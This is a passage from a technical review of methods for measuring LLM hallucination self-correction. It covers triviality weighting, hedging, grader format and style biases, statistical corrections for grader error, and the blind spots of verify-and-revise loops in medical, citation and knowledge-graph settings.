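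To find trivial claims, Core uses a list of "bleached" claims that are true of almost anything in the domain. For biographies, these include that the subject is a person and that the subject breathes. With *h* for a bleached claim and *p*(*c* | *h*) for the estimated probability that claim *c* is true given *h*, the weight of *c* is:

*w*(*c*) = min over *h* of −log *p*(*c* | *h*)

A claim that follows almost automatically from a bleached claim gets a weight near zero. Core then selects the claims that give the highest total weight without any selected claim entailing another. For example, "Michael Collins was the command module pilot for Apollo 11" entails "Michael Collins was a pilot", so only one of the two can count. Core also limits how many of the selected claims may lack support in the sentences they came from.

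To test Core, Jiang and colleagues trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, to write either trivial or repetitive biographies.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |

Core also lowered the scores of normal text, from 83.4% to 71.3% on medical questions with a different scoring program. An evaluator should therefore apply it to both drafts or to neither. (Filtering out irrelevant claims is a separate step.)

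Core would not fully expose the generalized revision in the four-way example. If it removed all nine generalities, the hallucination rate would rise from 10% to 14%, still far below the original 40%. Removing them prevents padding from improving the score, but finding out that nine errors were never corrected requires claim tracking as well as a precision score for the revised answer.

Not every narrower claim is empty, and a simple yes-or-no filter for triviality ignores the difference. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure the information in a claim by how many possible subjects it rules out. If *N* is the number of people in a database and *n* is the number who fit the claim, then:

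information = 1 − log(*n*) / log(*N*)

Their database, Wikidata, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. If someone was born in Manchester, changing "London" to "England" turns a false claim into a true one that is still informative. Goren and colleagues count the information in false claims too, so an evaluator who wants to measure useful content should add up only the scores of true claims.

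Goren and colleagues used this measure to compare narrowing with deletion. For each claim below a confidence threshold, the model wrote a series of less specific versions, and the program kept the most specific one that met the threshold. If none did, it dropped the claim. They plotted the error rate against the information retained over a range of thresholds and compared the areas under the curves. The area for narrowing was on average 21% smaller than for deletion on biographies and 13% smaller on a broader set of questions, which means narrowing left fewer errors for the same amount of information. With the same information retained, Chain-of-Verification's error rate was 16 points higher than narrowing's on biographies and 21 points higher on the broader set.

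### When hedging and deletion are worth having

Hedging can make an answer more honest. As Kim and colleagues argue, a confident error is more dangerous because it gives the reader no reason to check. In the four-way example, the model corrected none of the 12 false claims, but it hedged nine of them and none of the 18 true ones. A reader who looked up only the hedged claims would find nine errors, so the answer is more useful than the count of corrections suggests. A model that hedged all 30 claims would have the same count, but its hedges wouldn't show the reader which claims to check. Evaluators should therefore report both the share of false claims that the model hedged and the share of true claims that it hedged.

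Liao and colleagues provide some evidence about whether models hedge in the right places. They asked GPT-6 Astra to address a reviewer's likely concerns in paragraphs from papers written before ChatGPT. Two PhD students compared 58 claims from the original paragraphs with the full papers. The tracker had marked most of these claims as retracted. The students agreed that the model had changed 48 of them, and that 28 of these changes were warranted and ten unnecessary. They judged all 20 changes to claims they both considered overstated or contradicted to be warranted, and all four changes to claims they both considered supported to be unnecessary.

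The extra qualifications were less useful. Both students judged 36 of 60 redundant and only 16 warranted. In a separate test, four readers found these revisions harder to read than polished versions and thought the authors sounded less certain (3.4 out of 5, down from 4.4). People wrote these claims, and GPT-6 Astra qualified them more heavily than the other models tested, so the results may not carry over to a model revising its own hallucinations.

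A hedge also leaves the false statement in place, and the reader may remember or repeat it without the "possibly". In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) audited what correction did to claims, and told the model not to hedge because hedged language "can smuggle errors past verification". That makes sense when another program will check every claim. Without that check, the instruction could remove the only warning a reader gets.

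Deleting a false claim keeps readers from repeating it, but they may not notice that anything is missing, such as the year of the Nobel Prize in a biography of Fosse. If the model instead writes "I could not confirm the year," it gives no more facts about Fosse, but readers know what to look up. An evaluator can count this as open abstention and record silent deletion separately. Neither should count as a corrected error, because neither supplies the year.

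## When graders react to wording and format

Repair rates and claim fates are only as accurate as the grader's judgments, and graders can react to wording, layout and tone as well as to facts.

### Answers that a program cannot read

The simplest grader is a program that extracts a final answer from the model's text and compares it with the reference answer. If the program finds no answer, it usually marks the question wrong, even if the model worked out the right answer but ran out of tokens before stating it or stated it in an unexpected format. If the model then states that answer in full and in the expected format on review, measured accuracy rises even though its answer hasn't changed.

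*The Calibration Floor*, by Mingguang Chen, Bo Qu and Licheng Wang, separates the two effects exactly. Each question belongs to one of four groups: the program can read both answers, only the revised one, only the first one, or neither. Since unreadable answers count as wrong:

- Accuracy after = P(both readable, revised answer right) + P(only revised readable, revised answer right)
- Accuracy before = P(both readable, first answer right) + P(only first readable, first answer right)

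Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

total change = content change + format recovery − format loss

Only questions with two readable answers contribute to the content change, which is the share of all questions that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. Format recovery is the share of all questions where only the revised answer is readable and it is right. Format loss is the share where only the first answer is readable and it was right.

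For example, Qwen3.5-2B gained eight points, or 24 right answers, on 300 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam benchmark. The published shares imply that format recovery added 32 right answers and format loss removed one. They also imply that, among the answers the program could read both times, review reduced the number of right answers by seven.

Chen and colleagues applied the split to 29 combinations of model, task and review prompt, using Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and Gemma-4-12B. In the 12 combinations where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, the format effect exceeded the content effect by a median of 5.5 points. The largest gain was 58 right answers out of 400, for Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, and 55 of those were newly readable. The content effect was mostly close to zero for models with 4 billion parameters or more, and negative in five of six combinations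 for the two smallest. One exception, relevant here because it involves short factual answers, was TriviaQA, where the 4-billion model gained 3.0 points from changes to readable answers and the 9-billion model gained 0.7.

Prompt wording could even reverse the apparent effect of self-correction. In an early version, some models copied the placeholder "<answer>" instead of filling it in, and the review prompt led to long re-derivations that used up the token limit. Chen and colleagues fixed the prompts, raised the limit and compared the old and new results for eight combinations. The total change switched sign in four of them. For Qwen3.5-4B on the maths problems in GSM8K, it went from −6.8 to +1.0 points. Format effects account for all of that difference and for two of the other three reversals. The exception is the smallest model on ARC, a set of science questions, where the total change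 fell by 4.7 points while the format effect rose by 4.4. This may be because the early extraction program often misread multiple-choice answers.

Using the same symbol for two purposes can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues also ran another group's published procedure on Qwen3.5-9B. The procedure asks for the final answer between double hash signs, which the model also uses for headings. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points, although the content change was +0.5.

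When an unreadable answer becomes readable, the model may also have changed its answer. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept each model's reasoning fixed, added a line such as "Final answer (a single letter):" and restricted the next token to the permitted options, so that every answer was readable. If a gain came only from formatting, the total change should shrink to the content change. For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, the total change shrank from 14.5 to 5.3 points. The content change was less than one point, so this closed 67% of the gap between the two. The median was 71% across the six combinations where at least 8% of first answers were unreadable. (The paper reports eight such combinations, but only six in its table meet the threshold.) The rest of the gap could reflect genuine corrections, or the added line may have led the model to reconsider its answer.

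Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, showed the same pattern. Review raised their accuracy by 8.0 to 27.5 points in five tests, and the content change was zero in all five. This evidence is weak because between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, and data collection for Hy3 stopped early when the host withdrew free access.

The content change isn't a pure measure of reasoning either, as Chen and colleagues point out. A question joins the both-readable group only if its revised answer is readable, so revision affects which questions are in the group. If revisions of hard questions tend to run out of tokens, for instance, the group will contain too many easy ones. The split still adds up exactly for the full set of questions, but repair and damage rates from the readable group may not apply to the rest. Evaluators should therefore report the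 share of unreadable answers in each draft. Hallucination benchmarks also need a separate grade for these answers, since an answer the program failed to read is not a false claim.

Some grading errors do cancel out. When Chen and colleagues regraded Qwen3.5-4B's maths answers with a program that recognizes equivalent formulas, 92 of 326 answers went from wrong to right. The content change stayed the same to three decimal places, because the original grader had been equally strict with both drafts. (The model had also changed fewer than 1% of its readable answers.)

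### Phrases without facts

Graders of longer text can respond to phrases that contain no facts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six automatic metrics that score how well a summary agrees with its source. They searched high-scoring summaries for typical word pairs, which led them to the phrase "the document discusses". They then added either this phrase or a sentence saying that the summary agreed with the document. For most metrics, scores rose by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as when people corrected errors. In one hand-picked example, the score for a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76.

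A model that reviews its own summary may well add such a sentence, to report that the text now matches the source.

GPT-4o-mini, prompted to give a score directly, was the most robust of the six metrics. The added phrases barely changed its scores, and it distinguished real corrections from harmless edits. Its weakness was that it relied on its own knowledge. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it sources altered to contradict well-known facts, it scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered sources.

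Language-model graders can also penalize true details. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared human labels for 900 short answers with the verdicts of seven graders, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Under some prompts, graders checked whether the reference answer supported everything in the response, which makes any detail missing from a short reference look like a hallucination. Asking about factual correctness instead brought the verdicts closer to the human labels for most pairings of grader and answering model. The size of the bias did not depend on the grader's capability alone.

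With the stricter prompt, a revision that adds true background to the answer "Jon Fosse" would count as a new error, and one that removes it would count as a correction.

### Labels, authorship and newer graders

Telling a grader that a text has been revised can raise or lower the score. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) had six language models score refined answers with and without the refinement history. With the history, average scores rose for four graders and fell for two, and the largest change was a fall from 5.23 to 4.94. The paper describes a consistent preference for refined answers, but these averages don't support that claim. The history also included the original answer, so the graders may have reacted to the contrast between the two texts.

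Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested the label on its own by adding a statement that the response "has been carefully revised and professionally refined" to an otherwise identical answer. This was one of seven kinds of cue they tested on seven graders, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Across all seven kinds, unfavourable cues lowered scores sharply, while favourable ones had less effect. In three open models, they also found directions in the internal activations that corresponded to these biases. Shifting the activations along such a direction reproduced the biased scores on unmodified answers, and shifting them the opposite way restored the original scores on answers containing the cues. The bias is therefore systematic, and grading more answers won't average it out. Evaluators can avoid the revision cue by removing notes such as "Here is the corrected version"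 and hiding which draft is which.

Authorship is another possible cue. Five of the six models that Ye and colleagues tested scored their own answers higher on average than the other models did. Qwen2, for example, gave itself 7.64, while the others gave it 6.58. These averages don't prove favouritism, because a grader that scores every model generously would produce the same difference. *AgentHallu* (2026) also reports evidence against favouritism, as a grader based on GPT-5 scored GPT-5's explanations within 0.15 points of human ratings, about as close as for other models.

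Favouritism matters less when one model wrote both drafts, because a constant bonus to both scores cancels out. It can distort the comparison when a different model wrote the revision, or when revision brings the text closer to the grader's preferred style. In *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a study of ways to reduce hallucinations, GPT-5-chat both wrote and graded the answers. A human reviewer checked 20 trials and agreed that the answers graded "Better" were more useful, but found the grader somewhat lenient towards wordy text.

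In the more recent *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), six graders with a detailed rubric gave almost all answers with an inserted bias lower average scores than the clean versions, and did not generally reward padding. The padding result is reassuring, but a grader that lowers a score when the facts are unchanged would still distort a before-and-after comparison.

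Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models as graders of answers about images. In one condition they removed both the question and the image, leaving the grader with nothing to check the answer against, so its score should have fallen sharply. On average, scores fell by 99% of the maximum possible amount for Gemini 3 Pro and 92% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only 20% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1, a frontier model at the time, must have based its scores largely on how the answers read. All three models now have successors, which may behave differently.

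### How a change in style moves the measured rate

Two numbers describe a grader that gives right-or-wrong verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong, and specificity is the share of right answers that it marks right. The measured error rate is then:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 20% of the first answers are wrong, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Out of every 100 answers, it flags 16 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones, so the measured rate is 24%. The model then reviews its answers and adds hedges but corrects nothing. If the grader is more lenient with hedged text, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, it flags 12 wrong answers and 4 right ones. The measured rate falls by a third, to 16%, although the true rate is still 20%.

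Real graders can also move in the other direction. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes EMBER, a test built from 2,000 answers that people had already labelled as right or wrong. GPT-4o added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", and human annotators checked the results. The table shows how four graders scored GPT-4's answers. The last column applies each grader's rates to a batch in which 20% of answers are wrong.

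| Grader | Specificity, plain → hedged | Sensitivity, plain → hedged | Measured error rate, plain → hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.950 → 0.478 | 0.468 → 0.872 | 13.4% → 59.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.948 → 0.918 | 0.679 → 0.762 | 17.7% → 21.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.865 → 0.885 | 0.917 → 0.885 | 29.1% → 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.927 → 0.737 | 0.821 → 0.886 | 22.3% → 38.8% |

A model that only added hedges would appear to hallucinate far more than before if GPT-4o graded it, and slightly less if GPT-4 Turbo did. These graders are obsolete, so the sizes of the shifts are a poor guide to current ones, but an evaluator can't assume which way a grader will shift without testing it. Hedging barely affected human graders, who were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones.

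A grader has only a little justification for treating a hedge as a sign of error. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models were wrong in 64.0% of their hedged answers and 40.2% of their unhedged ones, but 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

### Correcting for grader errors

Solving the equation above for the true rate gives a correction that the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language-model graders:

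true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is 0.14/0.70 for the first answers and 0.11/0.55 for the hedged ones, which is 20% both times.

To estimate a grader's sensitivity and specificity, people label a sample of the items it graded. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to check GPT-5.4's judgements of whether two comments were similar. GPT-5.4 recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper used these two rates to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, which assumes that the rates are the same for every pair.

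The assumption is risky when the two drafts differ in style. An evaluator who applied the first draft's rates to the hedged draft would calculate 0.06/0.70, or 8.6%. This correction would increase the false improvement from 8 points to more than 11. Each draft therefore needs its own labelled sample.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows with real data that a shared correction can make a comparison less accurate. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A shared correction widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Comparing two drafts in different styles poses the same problem.

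Separate corrections removed the false certainty but left an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points. The interval is so wide because the correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is zero for a grader no better than chance. For Gemma's answers, this divisor was only about 0.09, so small errors in the estimated rates had large effects.

A more stable method, PPI++, starts from the human labels:

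estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the other answers − grader's rate in the sample)

The weight λ is close to zero for a poor grader, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, the estimate had the right sign but put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, three times the true figure.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure and reported no failures in one batch. When a grader flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives zero or a negative number, whatever the grader's sensitivity. Only human labels can show how many errors it missed.

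### Reword-only and hedge-only controls

Two altered copies of the first answer can show how much of a measured change comes from the grader:

- **Reword-only:** someone rewrites the first answer to match the revised one in length, layout and tone, without changing any claim.
- **Hedge-only:** someone leaves the first answer as it is and adds hedges like those in the revised one, on the same claims where possible.

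The grader scores both copies along with the first and revised answers, in random order and without labels. It should judge whether each underlying claim is true and record hedging separately. The first answer and its two copies then have the same true error rate. Any difference between their measured rates comes from the grader or, in long answers, from noise in claim extraction.

Suppose the measured rates are 24% for the first answers, 23% for the reworded copies, 16% for the hedged copies and 14% for the revised answers. Self-correction appears to lower the rate by ten points, but hedging alone lowers the measured rate by eight. The remaining two points understate the real improvement, because a grader with low sensitivity would have missed some of the errors that revision fixed. If the grader treats the revised answers like the hedged copies in the earlier example, 14% corresponds to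 a true rate of 0.09/0.55, or 16.4%, so the true rate has fallen by 3.6 points from 20%.

The edited copies also need checking. Ramprasad and Wallace used GPT-4 to make edits that were meant to be harmless, and they acknowledge that it may occasionally have changed a fact. Comparing the claims in each copy with those in the first answer would catch most of these errors. Where hedges are placed also matters, because a grader may react differently to "possibly" before a false claim than before a true one.

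A smaller test can isolate formatting. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) shows a grader the same true answer as plain text and with a bullet point in front, and asks which version is more faithful. The two versions always appear in the same order, so a grader that favours one position would appear to favour one format. Swapping the order in half of the trials would fix this.

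A grader that reacts to nothing would also pass all of these tests. QuestEval, one of the metrics that Ramprasad and Wallace tested, showed no meaningful gain when people corrected errors in a summary. The evaluator should therefore also grade a copy of the first answer in which a person has corrected some known errors and changed no other wording. If the measured hallucination rate doesn't fall for that copy, the grader can't detect a successful self-correction either.

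## Correction guided by an external fact-checker

A separate fact-checker, or verifier, can find the errors in an answer before the model revises it. The verifier's mistakes then affect the text as well as the measurement. The model rewrites true claims that the verifier wrongly flags and usually keeps false claims that the verifier misses.

### One pass through the loop

Masimov and colleagues built a typical verify-and-revise loop for questions about heart disease:

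1. **Draft.** GPT-5.4 answers the question in six or seven sentences without looking anything up.
2. **Claims.** A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, splits the draft into single claims. It sets aside claims about the individual patient, which a general guideline can't confirm.
3. **Retrieval.** For each remaining claim, a search finds the five most similar passages in treatment guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology.
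4. **Verdict.** GPT-4.1-mini reads the passages and labels the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable.
5. **Rewrite.** GPT-5.4 receives the refuted claims, with a one-line reason for each, and fixes them while keeping everything else.
6. **Recheck.** The new answer goes through steps 2 to 4 again. The loop stops when the verifier refutes nothing, or after three rewrites.

A loop that ends with no refuted claims has converged. Unverifiable claims don't trigger a rewrite, so an invented detail that the guidelines don't cover can remain unchanged.

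### Convergence and correctness

Convergence only means that the verifier no longer flags an error. The model may have corrected the error, weakened the claim, or reworded the same error in a way the verifier didn't detect.

Suppose 100 answers each contain one false claim, and the verifier has a 70% chance of catching it each time it reads a new version. The rewriter changes only the wording of flagged answers. The first check flags 70 answers, and the checks after each of three rewrites flag about 49, 34 and 24. By the verifier's count, the loop has removed two-thirds of the errors, but all 100 false claims are still there. A more accurate verifier would reduce this effect, but any converged answer would still get a perfect score from it, because the loop ends when the verifier finds no errors. The before-and-after comparison therefore needs a grader outside the loop.

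*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a gap between estimated and actual error rates in a related system. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered grade-school maths problems, and GPT-4o-mini accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the answer key. Another model replaced the rejected answers, and the small model trained on the replacements before the next round. The verifier's estimate of the error rate in the delivered answers was near 3% in every round, but the actual rate, measured against the answer key, was between 14% and 32%. The training made the small model worse, which the verifier's estimates did not show. This was a single training run on maths problems, so the exact error rates may not carry over to revised factual answers.

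### An audit of 606 flagged claims

Masimov and colleagues checked their verifier's objections by hand. A practising internist approved all 160 of their questions, which included 100 patient cases and 60 factual questions. They tested four retrieval settings: searching whole tables, searching tables split into single recommendations, searching the split tables with a filter for the right guideline, and searching them with a filter for the right guideline and section. Three runs of each setting produced 1,920 final answers. Within a run, all four settings started from the same draft for each question.

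The first check flagged 606 claims as refuted. The internist confirmed that 284 of these were hallucinations, meaning they contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, so the verifier was wrong. Fifty were correct according to another medical source and did not contradict the guidelines, and the remaining 37 followed a different edition.

Depending on the retrieval setting, between 44.7% and 50.6% of flags were true hallucinations, so counting every flag as a hallucination would roughly double the total. The setting with both filters had the highest share, but the difference could be due to chance because each setting had only about 150 flags. That setting also used the guideline section each question came from, which a deployed system might not know.

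The same claim often came up in several runs or settings, so the 606 flags covered 160 distinct claims. The table shows what happened to them.

| Audit verdict | Claims | Correct at the end | Narrowed | Made wrong by rewriting | Kept | Still refuted | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | 59 | 38 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Verifier error | 75 | 18 | 17 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Correct by another source | 18 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
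| Different edition | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The loop cleanly corrected 38 of the 59 hallucinations, or 64%. Most of the hallucinations were close to correct, such as a shifted numerical threshold or a treatment described as recommended when the guideline says only that doctors should consider it. But the fact-checker also wrongly refuted 75 correct claims, and the rewriter, instructed to fix them, made 15 false and weakened another 17.

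Between 85% and 95% of correction loops converged, depending on the setting. The verifier still refuted 76 claims in the final answers, but 27 of these were false alarms about correct claims. The other 49 were genuine errors: 26 unresolved hallucinations, 17 errors introduced by correction (35%), three claims from other editions and three new errors.

On average, a single run flagged only 36% to 41% of the 59 confirmed hallucinations, depending on the setting. Three runs together flagged 71% to 80%, and Masimov and colleagues recommend running the loop three times, since each answer costs less than two cents. However, each run checked a new draft rather than the same answer, and that draft may not have contained the same error. Single-run recall therefore understates how well the verifier detects errors that are present. On the other hand, the 59 include only errors that the verifier flagged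 at least once, so recall doesn't account for errors it never flagged.

A second verifier, GPT-5.4, judged all 606 flagged claims and 300 supported ones using the same passages. The two verifiers agreed on 74% of these claims, with a moderate Cohen's kappa of 0.505. GPT-5.4 also refuted 234 of the 284 true hallucinations, but it repeated 113 of the first verifier's 235 errors. If the loop rewrote only claims that both verifiers refuted, the share of rewritten claims that are true hallucinations would rise from 47% to 61%, but the loop would miss 50 of the 284. A second language model is therefore a useful filter, but it can't replace human labels.

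### Adding missed errors to the tenfold reduction

Masimov and colleagues conclude that the loop reduced hallucinated content by "roughly an order of magnitude". However, they compare different units, 284 hallucinated claims at the first check and 32 final answers that contained a genuine error (1.7% of all answers). Counted in claims, the total fell from 284 to 49, or about sixfold. Both totals leave out errors that the verifier accepted.

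To estimate those, the internist reviewed 100 of the 300 supported claims without seeing any verdicts. The 100 included all 11 claims that the second verifier had disputed, of which three were wrong, and a random 89 of the other 289, of which two were wrong. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the 300 gives:

(11/300) × (3/11) + (289/300) × (2/89) = 3.2%

Applied to the 14,274 claims that the verifier accepted, this projects to about 452 wrong claims, with a 95% interval from 95 to 963.

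The 300 claims came from the first check, so these missed errors were in the first drafts. They were probably in most of the final answers too, because the verifier had not objected to them and the rewriter had instructions to leave everything else alone. If they all survived, they belong in both totals:

| Missed errors | Errors in first drafts | Errors in final answers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
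| None (detected errors only) | 284 | 49 | 83% |
| 95 | 379 | 144 | 62% |
| 452 | 736 | 501 | 32% |
| 963 | 1,247 | 1,012 | 19% |

The loop therefore probably removed about a third of the errors, with a plausible range from 19% to 62%. This estimate is rough because it rests on five wrong claims identified by one expert. Rewriting may have accidentally removed some errors the verifier missed, which would make the true reduction larger. The reduction would be smaller if some rewritten claims were still wrong but the verifier no longer flagged them, because the 49 would not include them. The estimate also leaves out errors among unverifiable claims, since the expert reviewed only supported ones. A blind review of the final answers would give a more direct estimate.

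Most of the verifier's flags were wrong because few of the claims were hallucinations. The verifier caught 284 hallucinations in the first drafts, about 39% of the total, and missed 452. It flagged only 2.3% of the other claims, but these made up about 95% of all claims, so it raised 322 false alarms.

### Dead links and unsupported claims

A web link is easier to check than a medical claim. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 5% to 18% of the links cited by ten models and research agents failed to load. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, which suggests that the models had invented them.

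They then gave three models a tool called urlhealth, which requests each page and looks for an archived copy if the server returns a "not found" error. The models could check their links and replace bad ones. On 435 questions, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Here too, the tool that guided correction also measured the result. This is less of a problem than with the cardiology verifier, because a missing page needs little interpretation. But urlhealth could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visits. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these unclassified links in a real browser, all from answers written without the tool, and found that 11% were dead. If that share applies to GPT-5.1 with and without the tool, and about a fifth of its links were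 unclassified in each case, its broken links fell from roughly 18% to 3%. That is about a sixfold reduction, compared with the published 26-fold.

The comparison also can't show whether the models repaired links or just cited fewer. GPT-5.1 and Claude used the tool while writing, so they had no separate first answer to compare. GPT-5.1 produced about 46 links per question in the larger test without the tool, and 11 when it used the tool.

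A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, could not make good use of correct verdicts. It called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds, 48 apparently invented links remained, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were not live.

A live link doesn't show that the page supports the claim beside it. A model could replace a dead link for "Fosse won the Nobel Prize in 2021" with the Nobel Prize home page, and urlhealth would record a working link even though the year is still wrong. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of four AI search engines in which the citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Even a page that supports a claim may be wrong. An evaluator therefore has to score separately whether the link works, whether the page supports the claim and whether the claim is true.

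### Answers from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as the link between Australia and its capital, Canberra. In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained a small neural network, also called KG-Guard, to check answers taken from such graphs. For each question, a search selects part of the graph, and Llama-4-Scout chooses entities from it as the answer. KG-Guard flags any entities it classifies as wrong, and Llama-4-Scout answers again with the flagged names in its prompt. This repeats until KG-Guard flags nothing, up to a limit of five times.

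Sawczyn and colleagues scored the results against answer keys instead of using KG-Guard. The share of questions with exactly the right set of entities rose by about 17 percentage points on each of three datasets, with most of the improvement in the first round. On WebQSP, which consists of real search queries, precision rose from 60.2% to 75.8% and recall from 63.2% to 72.7%. Many questions still had a flagged entity when they reached the limit.

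Some of the gain, even in recall, could come from withdrawn answers rather than from the model finding correct entities it had missed before, if the score gives credit for declining unanswerable questions. On CWQ, a set of more complex questions, 68.8% of the final answers were exactly right, although the selected part of the graph contained a correct entity for only 39.9% of test questions. The model could return only entities from that part, so the score must either leave out many unanswerable questions or give credit for declining them. Sawczyn and colleagues also report no comparison with a neutral repeat or with randomly chosen flags, so the contribution of KG-Guard's verdicts is unclear.

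KG-Guard's flags were right more often than the cardiology verifier's, but it also flagged a larger share of correct answers. On CWQ, 86% of the entities it flagged were wrong, compared with 72% of all the entities the model returned. Flagging everything would therefore have been right 72% of the time. KG-Guard flagged roughly a third of the correct entities, whereas the cardiology verifier flagged 2.3% of the claims that were not hallucinations. A high initial error rate also makes a net gain easier to achieve.

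Training on labelled answers helped KG-Guard find errors that general-purpose models missed. On WebQSP, it caught 81% of the wrong entities. Given the question, the graph and the answers, GPT-5-mini caught 42%, and Llama-4-Scout, which had produced the answers, caught 25%.

### The error floor

Errors that the verifier never flags put a lower limit on the error rate. Let *q* be the share of claims that are wrong in the first draft, β the share of those errors that the verifier accepts, and *c* the share of detected errors that each round corrects. If the verifier always misses the same errors and rewriting adds no new ones, then after *t* rounds:

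error rate = *q*β + *q*(1 − β)(1 − *c*)ᵗ

The second term shrinks towards zero, which leaves a floor of *q*β. The table shows an example with *q* = 20%, β = 40%, *c* = 50% and a verifier that never flags a correct claim.

| Error rate after round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 20% | 14% | 11% | 9.5% | 8% |
| According to the verifier | 12% | 6% | 3% | 1.5% | 0% |

After three rounds, the error rate measured by the verifier has fallen by a factor of eight, but the true error rate has only about halved. In the cardiology study, the projected 452 missed errors out of 736 would make β about 61%. Even a perfect rewriter could then have removed no more than 39% of the errors.

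Rajput and colleagues derived this floor for a model that trains on the errors its verifier detects. They could not demonstrate it with real language models, because the training made those models worse. In a simulation where training did help, *q*β was 33% but the error rate settled at 25%, because learning from detected errors also fixed some undetected ones. Rewriting a few refuted sentences probably fixes fewer undetected errors, and it can add errors that the verifier misses.

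The blind spot, β, depends on both the model and the verifier. Rajput and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, used as the verifier on grade-school maths, accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. They attribute the difference to the larger model's subtler errors. A verifier that was adequate for one model may therefore miss a larger share of its successor's errors, so evaluators should measure β again when the model or the verifier changes.

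A stronger verifier can shrink the blind spot but may reject more correct answers. On harder maths problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 reduced β from 42% to about 5%. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong, which implies it rejected about 15% of the correct ones. A verify-and-revise loop would send those correct answers back to be rewritten.

If verifiers miss different errors, using several of them lowers the minimum error rate that correction can reach. In the simulation by Rajput and colleagues, four verifiers with independent blind spots lowered the final error rate from 25% to 14% but required four times as many checks. Checking a random 40% of items against the true answers and training on the errors lowered it only to 22%, because most of those items did not contain errors that the verifier had missed.

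False alarms also add up when any one verifier can trigger a rewrite. In the cardiology audit, 56% of the distinct claims flagged under all four retrieval settings were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one. It may be safer to send disputed claims to a person than straight to the rewriter. In the internist's blind review, 27% of the accepted claims that the second verifier disputed were wrong, compared with 2% of the other accepted claims.

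## Choosing questions, errors and conversations to test

Repair and damage rates also depend on which answers a model has to review. An evaluator can collect errors the model makes itself (natural errors) or insert errors (planted errors) into a text and see whether the model removes them.

If an evaluator plants an error in an accurate biography, such as changing Jon Fosse's birthplace from Haugesund to Bergen, the evaluator knows exactly what the model should fix, and every model can review the same text. Natural errors, which models make on their own, differ from model to model, so a low repair rate may mean that a model revises badly or that its errors are hard to fix. But natural errors are the ones users receive, and planted errors can be much easier to correct.

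### The same error in two places

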